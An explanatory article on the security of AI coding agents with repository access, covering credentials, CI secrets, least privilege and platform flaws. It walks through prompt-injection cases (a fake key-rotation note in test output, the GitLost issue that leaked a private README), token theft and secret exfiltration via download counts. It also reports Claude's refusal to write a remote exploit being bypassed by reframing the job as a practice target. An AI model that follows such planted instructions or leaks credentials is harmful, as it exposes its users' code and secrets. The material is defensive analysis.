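# What an organisation must trust when it gives an AI coding agent access to its repositories

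## What a coding agent is given and what a trust boundary is

A coding agent is a language model joined to software that lets it read files, run commands and change code over many steps. Examples include Claude Code, from Anthropic, and Codex, from OpenAI. Earlier assistants suggested lines of code for a programmer to accept or ignore, but a coding agent makes the change itself, so it needs access to the repositories where an organisation keeps its code. An organisation that grants this access depends on the model, the company that runs the agent, the credential (a token or key) that proves the agent may act, the texts the agent reads as it works, the tools it uses, and the people who check its work.

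### Repositories and sessions

A repository contains source code and the history of every change to it. Most organisations keep theirs on a code host such as GitHub. Programmers work on a branch, a parallel version of the code that they can change without affecting the main one. When the work is ready, they open a pull request, a proposed change that others can review before someone merges it into the main branch. People report bugs and request features in notes called issues.

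Most repositories are also connected to a continuous integration (CI) runner, a machine that automatically builds and tests the code when the repository changes. The runner often holds secrets, which are the passwords, keys and tokens that give access to other systems, such as the cloud account where the finished program runs. Changing a repository can therefore mean giving instructions to a machine that has access to those systems.

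An agent's session starts with a task, such as fixing a failing test. The harness is the software that builds the model's prompt, runs its tool calls and enforces its permissions. *Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) describes a loop in which the model reads the transcript so far and proposes a tool call, giving the tool's name and arguments. The harness runs the tool and adds the result to the transcript, which the model reads before proposing again. The tools read files, write files or run shell commands. Shell commands have by far the broadest effects, since an unrestricted command can reach the network, read secrets, install packages or rewrite the project's history. Once the agent has edited the code, it puts the edits on a branch and opens a pull request. The model itself only produces text, and the harness turns that text into effects, which is why Bouras and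 colleagues put their checks in the harness.

*Tracekit Box* (2026) lists what an agent needs even for a small job: network access to install packages and call the model, credentials for the model service and often for GitHub, and a way to hand back its work. Each of these can also be used to do harm. Data can leave over the network, the agent can send away any credential it can read, and the work it hands back may include changes to the files that determine what the CI runner does on the next push.

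### Three places to run an agent

An agent on a developer's own machine runs commands with the developer's privileges, as Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell*. The local program needs a key for the model service and a login for the code host. According to *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment* (2026), that login is usually a private SSH key, which may well give access to every repository the developer works on, regardless of the current task. The developer can see each command and refuse it, but may not watch closely, because the tools also let developers approve actions automatically. Many have good reason to do so, since the work goes faster.

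In the provider's cloud, the agent runs on a machine that belongs to the company selling the agent. An administrator typically connects the organisation's code host account to the provider by installing a connector app, and the agent uses the app's token rather than an employee's. Usually nobody watches the commands as they run, and whoever assigned the task comes back later to a pull request and a log. Running in the provider's cloud has the benefit of keeping the agent away from the developer's personal files and keys, but the organisation must also trust the provider's platform (its accounts, servers, connector apps and harness).

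Inside a CI runner, an event such as a new issue can start the agent without anyone asking for it, and the agent uses a credential that belongs to the automation. In the system that *GitInject* (2026) describes, the agent holds a token with write access to the repository, can run shell commands on the runner, and has to read text that outsiders wrote. GitHub's *Under the hood*, an account of the security design of its own agent workflows, presents work without real-time supervision as the way to scale software engineering, and then explains the risks. By default, everything in one of GitHub's automated jobs shares the same level of trust, and tokens and keys sit in environment variables and configuration files that every process on the machine can see. This was convenient when the processes were predictable scripts.

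The agent can do similar things in all three arrangements. *AgentBouncer* (2026) uses one system model for the user's machine, a development container and a CI runner, in which the agent has broad rights to read and write files, run code and send network requests, in a place that also contains API keys and passwords. The arrangements differ mostly in whose authority the agent acts under and whether anyone is watching.

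### Trust boundaries, and the odd meaning of "trusted"

A trust boundary is a point where data or commands pass between parts that deserve different degrees of trust, and which therefore needs a check. *Threat Modeling*, a set of course slides from Montana State University, defines it as the place "where the level of trust changes for data or code". With a web form, for example, anyone can type anything into the browser, so the server has to check what arrives. A boundary can also exist without a check. In the default CI runner, no check separates an agent that reads strangers' text from the deployment keys.

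The term "trust boundary" is newer than the idea. The threat-modelling blog Shostack + Friends checked the standard books and found that the first edition of *Writing Secure Code*, from 2002, doesn't use the term, but the second edition, published a year later, defines it. The term may now be falling out of use. Shostack + Friends' *Boundaries, Not Trust Boundaries (Threat Model Thursday)* explains that a new edition of the *Threat Modeling* textbook shortens the term to "boundary" because some learners never got past the word "trust".

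Calling something trusted is praise in ordinary speech, but in computer security it is closer to a warning. *What Is Security Engineering?*, the opening chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook, adopts the US National Security Agency's definitions, in which a trusted component is one whose failure can break the security policy and a trustworthy component is one that won't fail. In Anderson's example, an NSA employee seen selling key material to a foreign diplomat is trusted but not trustworthy, unless the agency authorised the sale. *Why Trust is Bad for Security* (Gollmann, 2006) describes trusted components as the ones "that can hurt you" and says that, in the usage of the 1980s, a trustworthy component was one that came with evidence that it would not fail. Gollmann's version is more useful to an organisation choosing a coding agent, because the organisation can ask what evidence there is but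 cannot inspect the agent's future behaviour.

By these definitions, a company trusts its agent as soon as it issues a credential that can do damage, however wary its staff feel. How much evidence supports that trust is still an open question, both for the agent and for everything else in the same position. A link is any part that must work correctly for the grant of access to be safe, and links include people, such as a tired reviewer, as well as servers. Anderson lists six meanings of "system", ranging from a single component to the hardware, software, staff, management and customers together. He writes that vendors and evaluators mostly focus on the narrower meanings, and that neglect of the human components is among the largest causes of security failure.

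### Least privilege, the confused deputy and the bugged compiler

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder proposed eight design principles for protecting information on shared machines. One of them, least privilege, is that every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. This limits the damage from accidents and attacks, and leaves fewer programs to examine after someone misuses a privilege. The principle is harder to apply to a coding agent because its jobs vary. A payroll program does much the same thing every month, whereas an agent may correct a typo in the morning and upgrade a database library in the afternoon. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) notes that permissions which are too tight can stop agents from completing tasks that call for different tools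 in different contexts. The easy solution is to grant enough access for the largest job the agent might ever get, but then every small job runs with the same rights. Saltzer and Schroeder also describe propagation, in which a party that has received access authorises another party in turn. An agent can do this when it hands part of its task to a second agent.

Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a story, which he calls "nearly true", about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler (a program that turns source code into a form a machine can run) had permission to write in its own system directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory, and the operating system let the compiler overwrite the billing information. Hardy explained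 that the compiler had authority from two sources, its own permission and that of the user who ran it, and had no way to indicate which one it was using for which file. The code was correct when written, but became wrong when somebody added the extra permission. He proposed using capabilities, references that both identify a file and carry the right to write to it, so that users can pass on only the access they already have. Bouras and colleagues class coding agents as the same problem, because the harness holds the user's privileges and the model chooses the names on which those privileges act.

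Thompson's Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), described a compiler altered to recognise the source code of the Unix login program and add a password that Thompson knew. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have noticed this, so he added a second alteration that recognised the compiler's own source and inserted both alterations again. After compiling this version once, he could remove both from the source, and each new compiler built from the clean source by the old one would still contain them. Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code protects against untrusted code, and that he could have used any other program that handles programs. A coding agent's session uses many such programs, including the package installer, the test runner and the harness. Reviewing the source code in the agent's pull request can catch many bad changes, but it does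 not check the tools that turn that code into a running service.

### Prompt injection

Unlike Hardy's compiler, which received its file names from someone entitled to run it, a coding agent can take direction from people who have no right to use it. Prompt injection is text placed in something the agent reads, written so that the agent treats it as an instruction. *Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta*, a set of course slides from the University of Texas, distinguishes the direct form, in which the attacker controls the prompt, from the indirect form, in which the attacker controls a file, issue, web page, email or tool output that the agent reads later. Indirect injection is the main worry with repositories. Bouras and colleagues give an example in which a doctored test prints an official-looking note saying that a signing key has changed and asking for it to be replaced in the source.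 The new key belongs to the attacker, who could then forge logins. The note contains nothing that looks like malware, and the file it names is an ordinary source file.

Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which text from a web form ends up running as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database never treats the data as a command. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models have no equivalent. A model receives one sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words) and predicts the next one, and nothing in that process marks some tokens as instructions and others as data. Liu and colleagues observe that coding assistants likewise receive the developer's request, the project's files and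 live data from outside as a single stream. Developers can label the untrusted parts and train a model to give priority to the real instructions. David C sees these methods as overlaying a distinction on a technology that lacks one, and he thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever eliminate prompt injection the way programmers can eliminate SQL injection.

This argument is about guarantees and leaves open how often attacks succeed. *GitInject* describes frontier models as increasingly resistant to malicious text in the body of an issue or pull request. Even a model that ignores nearly every planted instruction may offer no boundary an organisation can rely on, particularly if an attacker can file many issues. David C advises treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy" and putting the firm limits outside it, in ordinary software that does not depend on how the model reads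 a text. He passes on a rule of thumb from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's.

It is not always obvious which texts are trusted. For a session that a developer starts, Bouras and colleagues count the developer's request, the system prompt and the developer's private settings as trusted, and everything that comes from the repository or from command output as untrusted. An instruction file such as AGENTS.md is therefore untrusted. The harness loads it as guidance from the project's owner, but any contributor to the repository may be able to change it. The boundary is different in the CI setting of *GitInject*, where the text of an issue is untrusted even though it may have started the agent.

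### A payments company

Suppose a company has one private repository, which holds the code for its payments service. It buys a coding agent that runs in the provider's cloud, takes issues as input and opens pull requests. A customer complains that refunds in yen are off by a factor of 100. A support worker pastes the customer's email into an issue and assigns it to the agent.

The repository is private, and still the task itself contains a stranger's words. On the Willison and Bista rule the agent's privileges should now fall to those of a customer, who has no right to change the payments code, and the agent could not do the job for which the company bought it. So the company will break the rule, knowingly or not, and will lean on its other links. A session meets them in roughly this order:

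1. The credential. Before the first session, an administrator installs the provider's connector app and accepts a set of permissions, which every later session inherits.
2. The platform. The provider's servers receive the issue, start a machine, fetch the code and load the harness.
3. The text. The agent reads the issue, the instruction file, the source code and, later, whatever the tests print.
4. The tools and packages. The agent installs the libraries that the payments service needs, and may call an MCP server, a program that offers it tools or data through the Model Context Protocol.
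5. The model. It proposes every step, and it can propose a bad one with no attacker anywhere near.
6. The sandbox. This is an environment that restricts which files, processes and network addresses the agent's commands can reach.
7. The reviewers. A developer reads the pull request and decides whether to merge it, though in many set-ups the CI runner has by then already run the new code.
8. Detection and containment. Somebody at the company has to notice that a session went wrong, withdraw the credential and work out what the agent touched.

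## What the agent's credential allows

When a coding agent requests a file or submits a change, the code host checks the agent's credential and allows whatever it permits. The host has no information about the task or the model's reasons. In Plumb's *Monorepos make coding agents more useful* (2026), Erik Avakian, a former chief information security officer for Pennsylvania, advises security chiefs to start with the credential rather than the agent. He says they should find out whose identity it carries, which repositories it can read and write, and whether it can change workflows, reach secrets or get into other systems. If nobody at the company can answer quickly, he says, that is probably the first problem to fix.

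### Seven credentials an agent might hold

GitHub publishes a reference table of the credentials that programs can use, and its other help pages explain what each one reaches. An agent most likely holds one of these seven:

| Credential | Whose identity | Narrowest useful setting | Lifetime | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OAuth app token | The employee who authorised the app | All the employee's repositories, or only public ones | No fixed end | The employee; an organisation owner can block the app |
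| Classic personal access token | The employee who created it | All the employee's repositories, or only public ones | Expiry date optional | The employee; an owner can only bar such tokens altogether |
| Fine-grained personal access token | The employee who created it | Chosen repositories and permissions | Up to a year, or no expiry | The employee or an organisation owner |
| App installation token | The app | Chosen repositories and permissions | One hour | The app's owner; an organisation owner can uninstall the app |
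| CI runner's token | The workflow run | The repository that contains the workflow | The length of the job | Nobody by hand |
| Personal SSH key | The employee | All the employee's repositories | No fixed end | The employee |
| Deploy key | The repository | One repository, read-only | No expiry | A repository administrator |

A program receives an OAuth token after an employee approves the scopes (named groups of permissions) shown on a consent screen. An agent that works on private code needs the `repo` scope, which GitHub's *Scopes for OAuth apps* describes as full access to public and private repositories. The scope also covers collaborators, webhooks (messages that GitHub sends to an outside address when something happens in a repository) and the organisation's projects and team memberships. The employee can't limit this access to one repository, and GitHub's *Authorizing OAuth apps*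 says that access to source code can't currently be read-only. A company that gives an agent an OAuth token just to explain its private code therefore also lets the agent change that code. A scope never gives the program more access than the employee has, so an organisation owner's approval can grant far more than a new hire's.

A classic personal access token works much the same way, except that the employee creates it by hand and pastes it into the agent's settings. Fine-grained tokens are better because they allow more control. According to GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens*, the employee chooses the repositories and sets separate permissions for contents, pull requests, workflows, secrets and administration, and the organisation can require approval for each token. But a fine-grained token can't yet cover several organisations at once or reach GitHub's package registry, so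 an employee whose agent needs either may go back to a classic token. Both kinds stop working when the employee loses access, which is good for security but a problem when several teams rely on the agent. GitHub recommends an app for long-lived integrations.

An app has its own identity on GitHub. The administrator who installs it chooses which repositories it can access, and the software that requests each token can limit that token to fewer repositories and permissions than the installation has. If the request names no repositories or permissions, GitHub issues a token with everything the installation holds, so a token is limited to the task only if the platform was written to request that. Tokens expire after an hour, which limits the use of a stolen one, but the app obtains them with a private key, and a thief who takes the key can keep requesting new ones. When a company buys an agent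 with a connector app, the provider holds that key.

The CI runner's token is an installation token that GitHub creates for each job. It covers one repository and expires when the job ends, or after six hours at most on GitHub's own machines. Changes pushed with this token don't normally start further workflow runs. GitHub made that rule to prevent endless loops, but it also makes it harder for an agent in the runner to start new jobs by pushing code.

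A personal SSH key has no scopes, so it gives access to whatever its owner can access. A deploy key is an SSH key for a single repository, but GitHub's *Managing deploy keys* warns that a deploy key with write access can perform the same actions as an organisation member with admin access, and that it keeps working after the person who created it has left.

According to GitHub's *Token expiration and revocation*, GitHub revokes OAuth and personal access tokens that nobody has used for a year, and valid tokens found in a public repository. The one-year rule gives little protection here, because an agent that works every day uses its token too often for the rule to apply. An old token with too much access can therefore remain valid for as long as the agent is in use.

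### What write access reaches

The holder of a token can do more than the token's listed permissions show. A credential's effective permissions are everything it can be used to read, change or trigger, directly or through other systems. In a repository, most of the indirect access goes through the CI runner.

The runner executes commands listed in workflow files, which are stored in the repository. A workflow file also specifies which secrets those commands receive, so anyone who can change the file can pass a secret to a program of their choice. GitHub tells its users that anyone with write access to a repository has read access to all the secrets configured in it. The runner blanks out secrets in its logs, but GitHub doesn't guarantee this, because a program can transform a secret into a form that the filter doesn't recognise.

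GitHub therefore treats workflow files as a special case. An OAuth token needs the separate `workflow` scope to add or update them, unless the identical file already exists on another branch, and fine-grained tokens have a separate workflow permission. Withholding this access from an agent is worthwhile, but the agent can still change what the runner does if it can edit the files the workflow uses. A typical workflow contains little more than instructions to install the packages and run the tests. What those steps do depends on ordinary files, such as the package manifest (which can name scripts to run during installation), the build settings and the tests themselves.

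Suppose the payments company's workflow gives its test job a key to a test database. An agent without the workflow permission can't also get the deployment key from the runner. But it can write a test that misuses the database key, and on most set-ups the runner will run that test as soon as the agent pushes the branch. The runner also has its own token, which GitHub notes may have different scopes from the token used to change the file. An agent whose token has few permissions may therefore be able to act through a runner token that has more.

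If a credential can create other credentials, revoking it may not end all the access it gave. According to GitHub, SSH keys created with a fine-grained token keep working after an organisation owner revokes the token. An administrator who checks only the agent's current token would miss those keys.

In these cases, nobody checks new code before it runs with access to secrets. By default, GitHub doesn't run workflows on changes from its own Copilot cloud agent until someone with write access has looked at the code and approved the run, although a company can turn this off. For other agents, a company can get some of the same protection by keeping secrets out of any job that runs unreviewed code.

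### No walls inside a repository

Companies often keep the code for many projects in one large repository, called a monorepo. This suits coding agents, because an agent that changes a library can find every program that uses it. But a GitHub App's permissions apply to whole repositories. Plumb points out that they can't limit which directories of a monorepo an agent can read, so an agent that needs the refund code can also read the fraud rules in the next directory. It can usually read old versions of the files too, including passwords that someone deleted from the current files but not from the history.

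GitHub does have controls that work on parts of a repository. A company can require approval from a directory's owners before anyone merges a change to it. These rules govern what gets into the main branch, but they don't limit what the agent can read. Setting the harness to hide a folder from the agent's file tools also does little if the agent can run shell commands and get at a token that fetches the whole repository.

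A human attacker with the same credential could read the same files, but Avakian is concerned that an agent can search a large codebase and work out how its parts connect much faster than a person could. Researchers at the security company Hacktron reached OpenAI's internal monorepo through one employee's Codex environment, though they stopped before reading the source code.

Avakian recommends separate repositories where two pieces of code need different levels of trust. The agent can then no longer see how a change on one side affects the other, and programmers lose the same convenience, so separation makes little sense for every small library. But for signing keys, fraud rules or the code of a customer who has asked for isolation, a separate repository is the only read boundary the code host will enforce.

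### The payments company's two options

Suppose the payments company now has four private repositories, for the payments service, the mobile app, the website and the cloud configuration. A senior developer can write to all four and administers the payments repository. She could connect the agent by approving an OAuth token with the `repo` and `workflow` scopes, giving the agent her access. Or the company could set up a dedicated app, install it only on the payments repository, and allow it to read issues, write code and open pull requests.

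| Effective permission | Her token | Dedicated app |
|---|---|---|
| Read the payments code and its history | Yes | Yes |
| Push to any payments branch that the branch rules leave open | Yes | Yes |
| Read payments issues and open pull requests | Yes | Yes |
| Run code on the payments CI runner through tests and package scripts | Yes | Yes |
| Change the payments workflow files | Yes | No |
| Reach payments secrets that the test jobs don't already receive | Yes | No |
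| Change payments collaborators and webhooks | Yes | No |
| Read the other three repositories | Yes | No |
| Change the other three repositories | Yes | No |
| Reach the other repositories' secrets through their CI runners | Yes | No |
| Read and change her personal repositories | Yes | No |
| Manage organisation projects and team memberships, as far as she can | Yes | No |

The agent loses eight of the twelve permissions and can still fix the yen refunds. She would have granted those eight only because OAuth scopes bundle many permissions.

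The four that remain deserve as much attention as the eight that are gone. If the customer's email contains a prompt injection and the model follows it, the agent can still put a bad change into the refund code and run its own code on the payments runner. Narrowing the credential protects the rest of the company from a failure in the payments service, but it does much less to protect the payments service itself, which depends on the sandbox, the reviewers and the branch rules.

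The benefit is also easy to lose. An administrator in a hurry may install the app on all repositories, including any the company creates later. The provider may request more permissions than this task requires, because it sells one connector app to customers with many different tasks. The administrator can choose the repositories but must accept or refuse the permissions as a whole.

### GitLost

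In July 2026 the company Noma Security disclosed an attack that depended on this kind of excess access. The attack targeted GitHub Agentic Workflows, a new feature that lets users describe a job in ordinary language for an AI agent to carry out automatically. According to InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026), the workflow started when someone assigned an issue. The agent read the issue's title and text, could reply with a comment, and had read access to the organisation's other repositories, including private ones.

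Noma's researchers wrote a public issue that looked like a routine request from a sales executive after a customer meeting. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* reports that the agent followed the instruction in the issue, read the README file in a private test repository and posted its contents in a public comment. Noma named the flaw GitLost.

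The press disagreed about what kind of failure this was. SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Exposes GitHub Agentic Workflows to Prompt Injection* presents it as a security defect that attackers could exploit without authentication, whereas Expert Insights calls the agent misconfigured. The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reports the researchers' view that no change to the code can fix it. Each account is partly right. The researchers are right about the model, but the agent could not have read anything private for the planted instruction if its credential had covered only the public repository. The CI runner's token already has that limit, which suggests that whoever set up the workflow had supplied a broader credential.

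The Willison and Bista rule would have excluded this access too, since a stranger can't read private repositories. The company could also have kept the broad access and taken away the agent's ability to comment in public. Either change would have stopped this attack, but the model would have been just as easy to manipulate.

The researchers took the file from a test repository, so they proved that the route worked but did not show that any customer had lost code through it. The attack was "without authentication" in the sense that the attacker needed no rights in the organisation. But outsiders can't normally assign issues in someone else's repository, so a person or an automatic rule inside the organisation had to pass the issue to the agent. This requirement would not stop an attack on a company that automatically assigns every new issue to the agent.

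### Testing whether a permission is needed

Least privilege is hard to apply if nobody knows which permissions a task requires. *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes removing a permission and checking whether the agent can still do the task. The paper applies this test to instruction files, which may contain instructions unrelated to the agent's task. In its main example, a developer wants a function renamed, and the project's instruction file tells the agent to upload an archive to an outside server first.

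The test has four steps:

1. A language model translates the instruction file into a list of permissions. The upload needs three: to read the archive, to run the transfer program and to connect to the server.
2. The agent does the task in a sandbox that allows everything on the list.
3. The agent starts again from the same project, once for each permission, in a sandbox that lacks that permission. The instruction file stays the same, so the agent still sees the request to upload.
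4. Functional tests, written independently of the instruction file, check the code from every run.

Aletheia classifies a permission as unnecessary if the code passes the tests both with and without it, and if removing it reduces the operations that the remaining permissions actually allow. The second condition is needed because permissions can overlap. For example, removing permission to read one file doesn't show whether the agent needs to read it if the agent may still read the whole directory that contains it. Checking a list of *n* permissions takes *n* + 1 runs, and one unnecessary permission is enough to mark the file as suspicious.

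Shi and colleagues tested Aletheia, using GPT-5.5, on 314 malicious instruction files and 85 harmless ones. Aletheia flagged all 314 malicious files and three of the harmless ones. On the harmless files, the whole process took 44 seconds and cost 22 US cents per file on average.

The perfect detection rate is less impressive than it sounds because every file was tested on the same task, renaming one function in a small Python project. That task requires little more than editing a file, so an attack that needs passwords or network access stands out. Attacks would be much harder to detect in a task that legitimately downloads packages or publishes a release. The small number of false alarms also depends partly on the baseline, the set of permissions that the testers allow in every run. A harmless request for something in the baseline can never raise an alarm, because the baseline still allows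 it after it is removed from the list.

A failed run doesn't prove that the missing permission was necessary, since the agent may have failed for another reason. Two permissions can each be unnecessary on their own even though the task needs one of them, for example when two editing tools can do the same job. An unnecessary permission also doesn't prove an attack, because a file may include a permission that a different task will need later.

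Aletheia tests sandbox permissions and does not directly cover tokens. The same idea should work for them, though, because an app can request a token with fewer permissions than the app holds. A company could run a few dozen old tasks with one permission missing each time and see which tasks fail. This would be slower than the sandbox version and would miss rare tasks, but it would be better evidence of what the app needs than the provider's list of what it might need.

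### Recording both the agent and the person

Narrowing a credential's permissions doesn't establish who acted. If the agent uses the senior developer's token, GitHub records everything it does under her name, and an investigator can't easily separate her work from the agent's. If the agent uses an app's token, the records identify the app but may not show who gave the agent the task. Most of the credentials in GitHub's table belong to a single user, app installation, repository or workflow run.

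A technical standard for naming both the person and the agent in a token predates coding agents. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, which the Internet Engineering Task Force published in January 2020, lets a program trade one token for another. The program sends a token for the person and can add a second one for itself. The authorisation server checks them and issues a new token, which may have narrower permissions. Its "subject" field names the person, and its "actor" field names the program acting for that person. The standard calls this delegation and distinguishes it from impersonation, in which the new token names only the person. If an agent hands work to a second agent, the actor fields can nest to record the chain, but a server ignores earlier actors when deciding what to allow.

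South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, extend this approach to AI agents. They propose three linked tokens: one that identifies the user, one that describes the agent, and a delegation token that authorises the agent to act for the user within stated limits. A service that receives these tokens can check who is responsible for an action and whether it is within those limits. They also suggest translating limits written in everyday language into formal access rules that ordinary software can enforce.

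In February 2026, the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published a concept paper on the identity and authorisation of software and AI agents. The centre invited comments on a planned project to show how companies could use existing standards, including OAuth, to identify agents, control their access and log their actions. The paper imposes no requirements.

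The tools companies can use today are simpler. A GitHub App can request a user access token, which it holds on behalf of one person and which expires after eight hours by default. When GitHub's Copilot cloud agent makes a commit (a saved set of changes), GitHub names Copilot as the author and the developer who asked for the work as co-author. It also signs the commit and links it to the session log. When an automation starts the agent, GitHub attributes the work to the person who created the automation.

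Because GitHub records both Copilot and the developer who asked it for a pull request, it can stop her from approving that pull request, just as it stops her from approving her own. If a separate app records only its own identity, she might be able to request a change and then approve it as though a colleague had written it.

Even a perfect record of delegation does not solve the confused deputy problem. If the support worker at the payments company assigns the customer's email to the agent, the token could correctly name the support worker and the agent, but it would have no field for the customer whose words the agent is following.

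## The security of the platform that runs the agent

The payments company can confine its agent's app to one repository, but it doesn't hold the app's tokens. The provider's servers request them from GitHub when someone starts a task from an account with the provider. GitHub can't distinguish a task started by the senior developer from one started by a stranger who has taken over her account. The company therefore depends on how well the provider protects its customers' accounts, the connector app, the machines that clone the code, the harness, and the data it stores.

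### What an attacker gains from each part

Developers often sign in to the agent through single sign-on, in which one login service signs a person in to many other services. An attacker who takes over the developer's account can give the agent tasks and may be able to read its past sessions. Through the agent, the attacker can reach only the payments repository if the account uses the dedicated app, or nearly everything the developer can reach if it uses her OAuth token.

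The connector app's private key is a bigger target because a thief who copied it could request tokens for every organisation that had installed the app. The payments company could do nothing to protect the key, but the thief could not use it to reach the three repositories on which the company had not installed the app.

The cloud environment holds a copy of the code and, for at least part of the session, a token. Phantom Labs, the research arm of the security company BeyondTrust, found a way to steal that token from Codex, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI Codex vulnerability enabled GitHub token theft via command injection, report finds* (2026). VPN Central's *OpenAI Codex flaw let attackers steal GitHub access tokens through command injection* reports that Codex used a branch's name in the commands that set up its container, without checking whether the name contained commands. Anyone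 who could get such a name into a task could therefore run code in the environment that held the token. According to TechRadar's *'Not just development tools'*, OpenAI fixed the flaw with stricter input checks and tighter control of tokens.

A provider also stores prompts, pieces of code and logs of what the agent did. A dishonest employee or a thief with access to this storage can read the customer's code, and may be able to change it if the logs contain a credential that still works. VPN Central reports that BeyondTrust found that someone who stole a developer's Codex login from her computer could retrieve her task history and extract GitHub tokens from the logs. Even if the customer revokes a stolen token, the thief keeps any code already copied.

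An attacker who gets past the harness's checks can use the agent's tools and credential in one customer's session, but one who changes the harness's source code can reach every customer who installs the next version.

### From OpenAI's help forum to its source code

In July 2026, three Hacktron researchers reached OpenAI's internal monorepo, starting from its public help forum. In *Hacking OpenAI*, rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob (2026) explain that they chose the forum because its members could log in with their OpenAI accounts. They suspected that whoever controlled the forum could use this connection to get into other OpenAI services.

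The forum runs on Discourse, discussion software that another company makes and, in this case, hosts. On 23 July the researchers began to study how Discourse handles uploaded images. Discourse sent photos in the iPhone format to a separate converter that relied on a library called libheif. A flaw in libheif meant that a specially made image could run an attacker's code on the forum's server. The library's developers had changed the faulty code the year before, but Trent (2026) points out in *Claude Didn’t Hack OpenAI. OpenAI’s OpSec Did* that nobody had treated the change as a security patch, and the forum's copy of the library didn't include it. Discourse scored the flaw at 8.8 out of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS).

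Anthropic's Claude models did much of the technical work on this first step. Claude Opus 4.8 found that the library lacked the fixes but struggled to turn this into a reliable attack, and the researchers switched to Opus 5 when Anthropic released it. Plumb reports that Claude at first refused to write an attack on a remote server. The researchers then had it attack their own Discourse site as a practice exercise, and it broke in after four hours.

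Early on Saturday 25 July the researchers took control of OpenAI's forum, and within a few hours they had sent a report to OpenAI's bug bounty programme. Control of the forum had not yet given them any source code. The second flaw, a misconfiguration in OpenAI's own sign-on service, let them use the forum to take over the ChatGPT and Codex accounts of people who had logged in to the forum, without those people having to click on anything. Tom's Hardware's *Hackers breach OpenAI using Claude tools, gaining access to employee accounts* describes this flaw as a failure to keep forum sessions separate from OpenAI's other services.

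The researchers got into the accounts of several employees, one of whom had connected Codex to OpenAI's GitHub organisation. That afternoon they used that employee's Codex to open a harmless pull request in the monorepo. They stopped testing at about 15:30 UTC, less than 72 hours after their first discovery. OpenAI confirmed that evening that it had fixed its flaw, about 14 hours after the first report. Discourse had its own fix ready on Monday and also put image processing in a sandbox.

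OpenAI paid a bounty of $6,500 on 1 September. In a comment quoted in rootxharsh and colleagues' timeline, the company said that the award was for the flaw on its own side and that its programme explicitly excluded testing against the forum. The exclusion may be reasonable, since the servers belong to Discourse, but it meant that OpenAI offered no reward for examining the forum, where this attack began.

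The pull request proves that an outsider could propose a change to OpenAI's code from an employee's account. The researchers didn't try to merge it or test how much further they could go, so nobody outside OpenAI knows whether its reviewers would have stopped a harmful change. Trent argues that the headlines gave Claude too much credit for what was mainly a failure of identity management. This seems right from a customer's point of view, because without the sign-on flaw, the bug in the image library would have compromised only a forum.

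Customers were as exposed as employees. rootxharsh and colleagues write that, until the fix, anyone who logged in to the forum could have lost their ChatGPT and Codex accounts, along with any connected GitHub, Slack or email account. If the payments company had been using Codex, a developer who had once asked a question on the forum could have exposed the refund code. Someone assessing Codex for the company would probably not have asked about image uploads on a help forum.

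### Who may start the agent

A harness in a CI runner must control who can start the agent, because anyone can open an issue in a public repository. Anthropic distributes a GitHub Action, a ready-made workflow component, that runs Claude Code in a CI runner. By default, the action was supposed to start only for users with write access to the repository.

RyotaK (2026), in *Poisoning Claude Code*, found that the check let any GitHub App through without looking at its permissions. The programmers had apparently assumed that an administrator must have installed the app. But anyone can create an app, and it can open an issue in any public repository, even one where nobody has installed it. The Action also checked that the user was human, but only in one of its two modes.

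An outsider could therefore start the agent with an issue containing a prompt injection and get it to reveal credentials from the runner. Some of these credentials let the workflow prove its identity to Anthropic's servers and receive a token for the Claude GitHub App. The attacker could use them to obtain such a token, with write access to the repository's code and workflow files. Anthropic used a similar workflow in the Action's own repository, so an attacker could have added malicious code there and passed it on to every project that uses the Action.

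RyotaK also found a problem that required no app. Anthropic's example workflow for sorting issues turned on an option that lets any user start the agent. Anthropic's security documentation called this option risky, but many projects copied the example. An attacker could use the credential exposed this way to edit an issue after a trusted user had written it and before the agent read it. The harness checked who created the issue, but not whether the text had changed since. Anthropic now makes the agent ignore issues and comments edited after the workflow starts.

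### Three more flaws in the harness

At the Black Hat conference in August 2026, Novee Security presented flaws in Claude Code, Gemini CLI (Google's coding agent) and Codex. According to eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* (2026), the researchers tested the agents in the vendors' own GitHub repositories, and customers with similar default settings could have been exposed in the same way. Elad Meged, who led the work, says in Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026) that prompt injection only delivered the attacks, and that the vulnerabilities were in how the harnesses decided what to trust.

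Claude Code's tool for reading web pages had advance approval to access all of Hugging Face, a site where anyone can publish AI models. The CVE Program's *Claude Code* (2026), an entry in the public catalogue of known flaws, explains that the harness checked the site's name but not whose files the agent was requesting. Hugging Face counts downloads, so an attacker could make the agent encode secrets in a pattern of requests, then recover the secrets from the download counts. Restricting the agent's tools would not have prevented this, because the advance approval overrode the restriction.

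Google's advisory *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (OSV, 2026) describes two missing checks in Gemini CLI. When the agent ran unattended, it loaded settings from the project folder even if nobody had approved the folder, so a stranger's pull request could supply the settings. In a mode that approves actions automatically, the harness also ignored the detailed list of permitted commands, so an operator who had allowed one harmless command had in effect allowed all of them. Google had recommended a strict list for workflows that read strangers' issues, and operators who followed that advice were relying on a restriction that the harness didn't apply.

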